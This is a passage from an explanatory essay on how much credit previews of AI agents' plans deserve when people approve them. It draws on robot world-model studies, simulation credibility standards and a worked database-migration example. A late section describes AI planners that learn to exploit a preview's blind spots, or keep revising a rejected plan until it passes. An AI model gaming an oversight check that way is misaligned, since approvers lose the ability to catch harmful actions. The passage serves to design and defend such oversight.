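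The same study shows why evaluators should score the predictions themselves and not just the safety of the result. In one experiment, a guard blocked an agent's action whenever the prediction looked too risky, and the researchers varied where the prediction came from:

| Source of the prediction | Safety score (0–100) | Task completion (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| World model | 85.1 | 82.4 |
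| Sandbox run of the proposed action | 84.7 | 78.3 |
| World model with its risk warnings reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |

Reversed warnings produced the highest safety score, presumably because an agent that completes so little has few chances to break a rule. Judged by safety scores alone, the worst predictions might look like the best. Running each action in a sandbox copy gave correct information about that action, but the agent still broke rules later in the task. A preview has to run the whole plan to catch such problems.

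### Predicting what a robot will do

Robot researchers have collected many more pairs. A robot's *policy* is the trained program that turns camera images and instructions into movements, and researchers want to compare policies without running thousands of real trials. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) therefore treats the correlation between simulated and real success rates as a key measure of a world model.

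A simulator can do well on that measure and still predict single runs badly. Suppose a policy succeeds in 50 of 100 real attempts, and the simulator also shows 50 successes. The simulator has the success rate exactly right, but if 25 of its successes match attempts that really failed, it predicts single attempts no better than a coin toss.

Three of the studies below compared success rates: *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), *PlayWorld* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). *WALL-SS* (2026), from the company X Square Robot, also checked single runs. All four used video world models, while Badithela and colleagues used a physics simulator.

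| Study | Evidence | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* | 8 policies, over 1,600 real trials | Success rates | Good ranking, but predicted rates too low |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 policies, 90 matched sessions each | Success rates | Correlation of 0.983 |
| *PlayWorld* | 20 real and 50 simulated runs per policy | Success rates | Correlation of 0.88 |
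| *WALL-SS* | 600 matched pairs of runs | Ranking and single runs | 89% of policy pairs in the right order; 88% of outcomes right |
| Badithela and colleagues | 2 policies, about 120 objects | Matched cases | Correlations of 0.72, 0.59 and −0.05 |

The impressive correlation of 0.983 is calculated from six pairs of averages, one pair for each policy. It would be just as high even if the simulated and real successes fell in different sessions.

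Badithela and colleagues matched cases in different ways to calculate their three correlations. For the highest, they averaged each object's real score over five starting positions, which reduces some of the effect of chance in single attempts. The other two used single combinations of object and position. The correlation was 0.59 with four positions, but it disappeared when they excluded the hardest one. The simulator's results evidently reflected that one position was harder than the others, but they did not predict which attempts would succeed among the easier ones. An approver would often need this second kind of prediction.

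Paired runs can also correct a simulator's average. Badithela and colleagues calculate:

estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real − simulated) in the paired runs.

If the simulator gives 70% and real runs average 10 points lower than their paired simulated runs, the corrected estimate is 60%. This correction reduced the number of real trials needed for an equally precise estimate by 20% to 25% when simulated and real results were at least moderately correlated, but not at all when they were uncorrelated. It applies to the average and does not make any single prediction more accurate.

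*WALL-SS* has the best results for single runs. X Square Robot ran five versions of a policy on six tasks, such as pouring water and putting an item in a drawer, from 20 matched starting positions each. The policy reacted to the generated video just as it would to real camera images. People who did not know the source of each video judged the outcome:

| | Robot really succeeded | Robot really failed |
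|---|---|---|
| World model showed success | 240 | 45 |
| World model showed failure | 28 | 287 |

The real robot failed in 45 of the 285 cases (16%) where the model predicted success. That figure depends on how often the robot succeeds overall. If the model made errors at the same rates for a policy that succeeds in only 10% of attempts, more than half of the model's predicted successes would be wrong. An approver therefore cannot assume that the 16% applies to a weaker system or a harder task.

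### Errors in the plan's favour

False successes are the more dangerous kind of error, and they may occur because world models learn largely from recordings of robots completing tasks correctly. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), a real robot failed to lift a milk carton, but the generated video showed it succeeding, with no visual flaw. In *DreamTrue* (2026), existing world models likewise showed failed grasps as completed tasks. That study used a physics simulator to determine the correct outcomes, so it could not reveal errors that the simulator and the world models shared. X Square Robot trained its model on failures and recoveries as well as successes, but the model's predictions were still too optimistic about contact, especially when one object had to fit into another.

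The bias can also go against the plan. Google DeepMind's simulator made robot policies look worse than they were, and in some of its videos objects appeared from nowhere. It still helped find hazards. In one simulated run, a robot reaching for a red block touched a person's hand, and in another it closed a laptop on a pair of scissors. The team recreated both scenes with props and saw the same behaviour. These predictions were correct, but a few examples cannot show how many hazards the simulator missed.

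Settings can change the result too. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports that some world models ranked two policies in the reverse of their real order when they generated video in two refinement steps. An operator who uses fewer steps to save money may therefore lose the accuracy that the evaluators measured, so the test record should include the settings.

The choice of test plans also affects how reliable previews appear. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misjudge a new one that reaches unfamiliar states or exploits a flaw in the model. A planner that submits only its best-looking plan creates a similar problem, even if it isn't trying to deceive. At the *WALL-SS* error rate, a plan that would fail has about a 14% chance of a successful preview. If a planner tries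 20 such plans and the errors are independent, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will look successful, and the approver will see that one. Evaluators should therefore test previews on the plans a planner selects, because a random sample of proposals would make the previews look more reliable than they are.

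## Deciding how much approval a preview can earn

A training simulator earns credit for preparing a pilot, who will still judge every real flight. If the simulated aeroplane floats slightly too long before touchdown, the pilot can notice the difference in the real one and adjust. A preview of an AI plan would instead earn credit for forecasting a single run. If the forecast fails to show that the agent will delete the wrong records, the approver may find out too late to do anything about it.

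The two uses therefore need different kinds of accuracy. A simulator can leave out something real and still teach well, as the experiments on motion showed for experienced pilots, but a preview that leaves out a real effect may lead the approver to accept a plan they would otherwise have rejected. But a preview does not need to look or feel real, so an accurate list of the records the plan will delete is enough.

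A pilot also keeps a skill for many flights, and an examiner can test it before the first one. A preview covers a single run, and nobody can check it until that run is over. So an organisation can only test the method that produces its previews, then decide whether the next plan is similar enough to the plans used in the test.

### Simulation as evidence that a product is safe

Regulators face a problem more like this one when a manufacturer uses simulation to show that a product is safe. The simulation's results are then part of the case for approval.

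The EU's Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of automated driving systems, lets manufacturers use virtual tests if they can show that the simulation is credible. Under the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, they must explain what the simulation can do, how accurate it is, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need and whether it suits the system under test. This assessment defines the conditions under which the simulation can support an approval.

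The manufacturer has to justify the tolerance it allows between simulated and real results, estimate the uncertainty in the results, and add safety margins to match. The approval authority examines the documents and may run its own physical tests. Unlike the FAA's simulator standards, the regulation sets no numerical tolerances. That is understandable because driving simulations vary so much, but it means two manufacturers could justify different tolerances for much the same test.

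These rules are still current. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for automated valet parking but left the credibility assessment unchanged.

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must combine simulation with track tests and real-world trials, and keep monitoring the vehicles after they enter service. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft regulations, reports that authorities may also demand demonstrations, audits or further tests.

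Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reported that the draft applied its credibility requirements to track and road tests as well as simulation. This makes sense because a test track, like a simulation, is a substitute for the public road and can differ from it. A limited trial of an AI plan has the same weakness if the customers in it differ from the rest.

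Officials are still working out how to apply the UN rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules, gives March 2027 as the earliest likely date for adopting the official guidance. One proposal listed on the site would let assessors run their confirmatory tests virtually if the tests stay within the simulation's scope and capability.

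A close match between simulation and reality is only part of the evidence. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, points out that what testers conclude also depends on which scenarios they chose, how they defined a failure and what they left untested. Similarly, a preview could correctly predict every change to a database and still mislead a company that forgot to count a privacy breach as a serious effect.

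### Matching the proof to the reliance

Several of these frameworks call for more evidence when a wrong decision would do more harm and when the decision depends more on the simulation. One is V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for models used with medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration builds on it in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023).

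According to StarFish Medical, a device design company, the process has nine steps and starts with how the developer will use the model and what the risks are. A developer therefore has to show that a model is credible for a stated purpose, since it may be good enough for one decision but not another. For example, a simulation that helps engineers choose which implants to test in a laboratory needs less proof than one that replaces the laboratory test.

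The FDA's guidance covers models based on physics or known mechanisms and excludes standalone machine learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. A preview that runs a company's own software in a sandbox resembles the covered models more than a language model's guess about how customers will react does.

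NASA (2024) turns the same two considerations into a grid in NASA-STD-7009B, its current standard for models and simulations. The grid shows when a project should follow the whole standard:

| Influence of the simulation | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Optional | Discretion | Full | Full | Full |
| Significant | Optional | Discretion | Discretion | Full | Full |
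| Moderate | Optional | Discretion | Discretion | Discretion | Full |
| Minor | Optional | Optional | Optional | Discretion | Discretion |
| Negligible | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Discretion |

"Controlling" means that the simulation is the only information available. At the other end of the scale, the decision is based mainly on observations of the real system. The EU's driving rules use the same two factors and also sort simulations into three groups, but have no grid.

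NASA grades the evidence from 0 to 4 on 11 factors. To reach level 2 for validation, a simulation has to agree with data from a similar system. Level 3 requires data from the real system in a representative environment, and level 4 requires agreement on every output across the system's full range of operation. NASA advises against combining the factors into one score. It also sets no minimum levels, so each project has to decide what is good enough.

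The standard separates the assessment of a simulation from the assessment of each use. Developers record the *permissible uses* when they finish the simulation, and later users check their intended use against that record. A proposed use gets the top level only if it falls within the validated conditions and is nearly identical to earlier uses. NASA (2026) has since added guidance on AI models to the handbook that accompanies the standard.

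### Levels for learned simulators

A proposal by Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, deals directly with world models that judge robots or automated vehicles. It has five levels, and a model has to satisfy each before moving to the next:

| Level | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The generated world looks coherent |
| L1 | Different actions lead to suitably different results |
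| L2 | The model has stated limits, and detects and refuses cases outside them |
| L3 | Evaluators can tell the model's failures from those of the system under test |
| L4 | Good results in the model predict good results in reality, within the limits |

When the researchers applied the lower levels to two driving models, the one with better image quality followed the commanded actions less well. Two models are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show that a convincing video can be a poor forecast.

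The levels have had little testing, and the researchers say it is not yet known whether they are sufficient or in the right order. L4 is also too weak for approving individual plans if its evidence is a correlation between average results, as in several of the robot studies. A company approving one plan at a time would need evidence that pairs previews with real runs of the same plans.

### A worked example

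Suppose a company has 40,000 customer records in an old database. An AI agent proposes to copy them to a new database on the company's servers, give 35 support staff access to it, start using the new records to bill subscriptions, email every customer about the change, and then delete the old records.

The company could grade its preview system separately for each type of effect, much as the EU will grade a simulator's features:

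| Grade | Evidence for one type of effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | No adequate comparison between previews and real outcomes |
| 1 | Previews matched real outcomes on similar systems elsewhere |
| 2 | Previews matched real outcomes on this company's systems, for ordinary plans |
| 3 | Grade 2, and the previews caught every one of at least 59 serious effects that testers had planted |

For permissions, a match might require the exact list of people who can open each record, but for undelivered emails, a total within 20% might be enough.

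Suppose testing produces these grades:

| Type of effect | How the preview predicts it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Runs the plan on a fresh copy of the database | 3 |
| Permissions | Runs the plan on a copy of the access rules | 2 |
| Payments | Uses the payment company's test system | 1 |
| Outside services | Uses a model of the email provider, tested at other companies | 1 |
| People's reactions | Asks a language model how customers will respond | 0 |

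This preview combines several simulations, and an error in one can affect another. If the file preview wrongly merges two customers, the payment preview will charge one of them twice and the other not at all. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) reviews five approaches to credibility, including the EU's driving rules, and concludes that extending them from single models to combinations is an unsolved problem. The company should therefore base each grade on tests of the complete preview, because testing each part separately would miss errors that arise when the parts work together.

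The grade an action needs depends on how easily the company could undo it and how much other evidence the company has. In a limited live trial, the company carries out the action for a few records or customers and checks the results before continuing.

| Role of the preview | Easily undone | Costly to undo | Cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minor check beside stronger evidence | 0 | 1 | 2 |
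| Main evidence, with a limited live trial | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The only evidence | 2 | 3 | Never enough |

These thresholds are judgements, like many of the limits on simulator credit. A company could adjust them once it had seen how often its previews were wrong. As with the EU's simulator grades, the preview has to meet the required grade for every effect of an action.

### What may proceed

| Action | Deciding grade | Can the company undo it? | Result |
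|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the records | Files, 3 | Easily | Proceed on the preview alone |
| Give staff access | Permissions, 2 | At a cost | Hold a limited live trial first |
| Charge subscriptions | Payments, 1 | At a cost | Rely mainly on other evidence |
| Email all customers | Reactions, 0 | No | The preview cannot support it |
| Delete the old records | Files, 3 | No | Delete after a live trial |

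**Copying** needs grade 2 and has grade 3, but only if an administrator has confirmed that nobody else can open the new database yet. If all staff could read it from the start, copying would also change permissions. That change would need grade 3 without a trial, because the company cannot make people forget what they have read.

The company could first apply the change in staff access to three support workers and 200 records, then check what each worker can open. If the result matches the preview, the company can extend the change to the other 32 workers.

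The preview of **payments** is too weak to be the main evidence, even with a trial. Finance staff could compare the new list of charges with last month's, customer by customer, then charge 50 customers and check their accounts. The preview might still reveal a mistake, but the approver should be willing to go ahead without the preview.

For the **email**, the sandbox can reliably show which address will receive which text, so the approver can use it to catch a message addressed to the wrong person. It cannot show whether customers will mistake the email for a scam. The preview has grade 0 for that effect, and the approver should decide as if there were no prediction of customers' reactions.

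Sending the email to 200 randomly chosen customers first would help with common reactions. If 1% of customers would call the company in confusion, the chance of at least one call from the trial group is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87%.

A reaction shared by one customer in 1,000 would have only an 18% chance of appearing, although about 40 people in the full mailing would have it. The company could send the rest in growing batches and pause after each. If even one bad reaction would be unacceptable, someone has to improve the email, because neither the preview nor a small trial can rule that out.

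Deleting the old records comes last. The company could run on the new database for 30 days while keeping the old one unchanged. That period would include a round of monthly charges but few annual renewals, so keeping an archive for a year might be wise.

### Limits, expiry and a live remainder

The preview system needs a statement of what it may be used for. In this example, the statement might cover up to 50,000 records, a fixed list of database commands, plans of up to 60 steps, and named versions of the agent and the software.

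NASA allows people to use a simulation outside its limits if the results carry a warning stating which limit was exceeded, by how much and with what consequences. Oefinger and colleagues want the model to refuse such cases. For an AI plan, a warning seems adequate when the action is easy to undo, but refusal is safer for permanent actions because a busy approver can click past a warning.

The company should also add a margin for known errors, as the EU requires for driving simulations. Suppose the preview predicts 300 undelivered emails, and in earlier tests the real number was up to twice the prediction. The approver should plan for 600. If the email provider suspends senders at 500, the company should clean its address list before sending.

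A grade should lapse when something it depends on changes. NASA asks developers to state which changes to the real system would make a simulation obsolete. In the example, a database update could change what a command does, so the file and permission grades would lapse until the company repeated the tests. A new payment system would affect the payment grade and any other results that rely on it.

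A new version of the agent might write different kinds of plans, even though the sandbox would still calculate each command the same way, so the grades should lapse until the company has tested a sample of the new plans.

Good records make these retests easier. The EU requires manufacturers to store every version of a simulation that has produced certification data and to trace results to the version that produced them. Manufacturers must also be able to reproduce the results of a model that involves chance. This would be useful for previews from language models, which can answer the same question differently each time.

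An individual preview goes out of date much sooner than the system's grade. A preview run on Monday no longer describes the current database if 300 customers have changed their details by Thursday. The agent should carry out exactly the plan that the approver saw, compare each step's result with the prediction, and stop when they differ. This can prevent an early error from spreading through the rest of the plan, but the comparison cannot detect an effect that nobody records.

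Some of the work should always remain live. Airline pilots still fly under supervision after training at Level D, and the first emails, first charges and 30-day trial serve a similar purpose here. The company could also randomly select one in 20 of the plans that qualify for preview-only approval and give them a full human check. These checks would keep producing evidence after approvers had started to rely on the previews.

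The EU's driving rules similarly require manufacturers to report each year on safety-related events and show that performance on the road is consistent with the pre-sale assessment. In the example, if the preview misses a serious effect, it should lose its grade for that type of effect until someone finds the cause.

### No fixed type to measure

A Level D simulator represents one variant of an aircraft, and airlines may use that variant for decades. But a company's software may be unique and change every week, and each plan is new, so it may be unclear what the evaluators would be measuring.

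Evaluators can measure the parts of plans that recur. A new plan usually combines familiar commands, and deleting a record works much the same way whether the agent is tidying a mailing list or moving a database. The grade can therefore apply to a particular set of commands on a particular software version. Retesting is also much cheaper than it is for aircraft, because a company can run hundreds of test plans overnight on copies of its database. Evaluators still have to test complete plans, since familiar commands can interact in unexpected ways.

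This reply works best for a sandbox, where the company can list the permitted commands and block everything else. A learned world model's limits depend on its training data, and nobody can list them as precisely. Oefinger and colleagues say that general methods for declaring those limits and reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs do not yet exist. When a preview predicts how people will react to news they have never received before, the objection succeeds, and the preview should stay at grade 0.

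### Serious effects are rare

A clean record on thousands of ordinary plans shows little about how well previews catch serious effects, so testers need to plant some in sandbox plans. One plan might delete the wrong table, and another might give a contractor access to payment details. These numbers show how many the previews have to catch:

| Planted effects | Missed | What the result supports, with 95% confidence |
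|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | Previews catch at least 95% |
| 93 | 1 | Previews catch at least 95% |
| 299 | 0 | Previews catch at least 99% |

The first row uses the same calculation as the bound for 300 clean previews, with 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05.

Previews that show 95% of serious effects can still miss a lot of harm. If one plan in 200 has a serious effect and previews miss 5% of those effects, one plan in 4,000 has a serious effect that its preview does not show. A company that runs 10,000 plans a year would have two or three of these. The company might accept that rate for actions it can reverse in minutes, but the rate is a good reason never to approve a permanent action on the basis of a preview alone.

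The calculation also assumes that the planted effects resemble the real ones, but testers can only plant harms that somebody has thought of. Using past incidents and asking a separate team to design the tests would help, but the 95% figure still would not apply to entirely new kinds of harm. Live trials and the ability to undo an action offer some protection against those.

### Planners that exploit the preview's errors

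Picking the best-looking of many drafts already favours misleading previews, and training a planner on previews can make this worse. Researchers have repeatedly seen systems optimised against a learned model find situations that the model predicts badly. The system's predicted score keeps rising while its real performance levels off or falls.

Oefinger and colleagues explain that learned simulators are vulnerable because they usually learn from recordings of people or systems that chose sensible actions, so they have few examples of unusual ones. When a planner tries unusual actions, the simulator has little evidence for its predictions.

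The harm depends on how the planner uses the preview. Suppose 5% of its draft plans have a serious effect, the preview misses 10% of those effects, and it never raises a false alarm. If the planner just discards drafts with alarming previews, the share of the remaining plans with a serious effect is:

(0.05 × 0.10) ÷ (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95) ≈ 0.005, or 0.5%.

Now suppose that training on previews has taught the planner to produce only the kinds of harm that the preview misses. If 5% of drafts are still harmful, all of them now pass the preview, so 5% of the plans that reach the approver have a serious effect. The measured miss rate no longer applies, even though the preview system has not changed.

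The best protection is to keep the approver's preview out of the planner's training and search. The planner can use its own world model to improve its drafts, then submit the result to the separate system that produces the preview. The company can also limit the number of submissions for each task and show the approver how many earlier versions failed. Without a limit, the planner could keep changing a rejected plan until it no longer triggered an alarm.

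A second preview that works differently would also help, as long as the planner gets no feedback from it. If a world model predicts success but a sandbox run fails, the disagreement is a reason to investigate.

These measures reduce the problem but don't remove it. Records of approved and rejected plans are useful training data, and a later version of the planner could learn the preview's weaknesses from them. The company would have to keep those records out of training or test the preview again on the new planner's chosen plans. Leaving the records out could make the planner less useful, so the company would be under some pressure to include them.

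### Approvers who trust the grade too much

An approver who sees "grade 3" may stop reading the preview. The grade covers only one type of effect, and only for plans within the stated limits, but a busy approver may take it as approval of the whole plan.

Better reporting is part of the answer. NASA requires reports to decision makers to include the uncertainty in a simulation's results, or a clear statement that nobody has estimated it. The reports must also include warnings about broken assumptions and known defects. The EU rules stress that users need to understand a simulation's limits so that they do not misinterpret the results. A preview of an AI plan could mark customer reactions "not predicted" instead of showing a plausible paragraph written by a language model.

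But longer reports can make people read less carefully. A stronger remedy is to have software enforce the grades, so the approver doesn't have to interpret them. The software would block the deletion until the 30-day trial had ended, whatever the approver thought of the preview. The approver would see the predicted effects and the gaps, and might not need to see the grade.

The company can measure whether this works by occasionally sending approvers a harmless test plan with a planted fault. Suppose they catch 90 of 100 faults when the screen shows no grade and 60 of 100 when it shows a high one. Showing the grade has then made approval less safe, even if the grade is correct, and the company should remove it. If approvers miss many faults either way, their approval adds little protection, and the company should require a live trial or an independent check for actions it now allows after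 only a preview and a signature.
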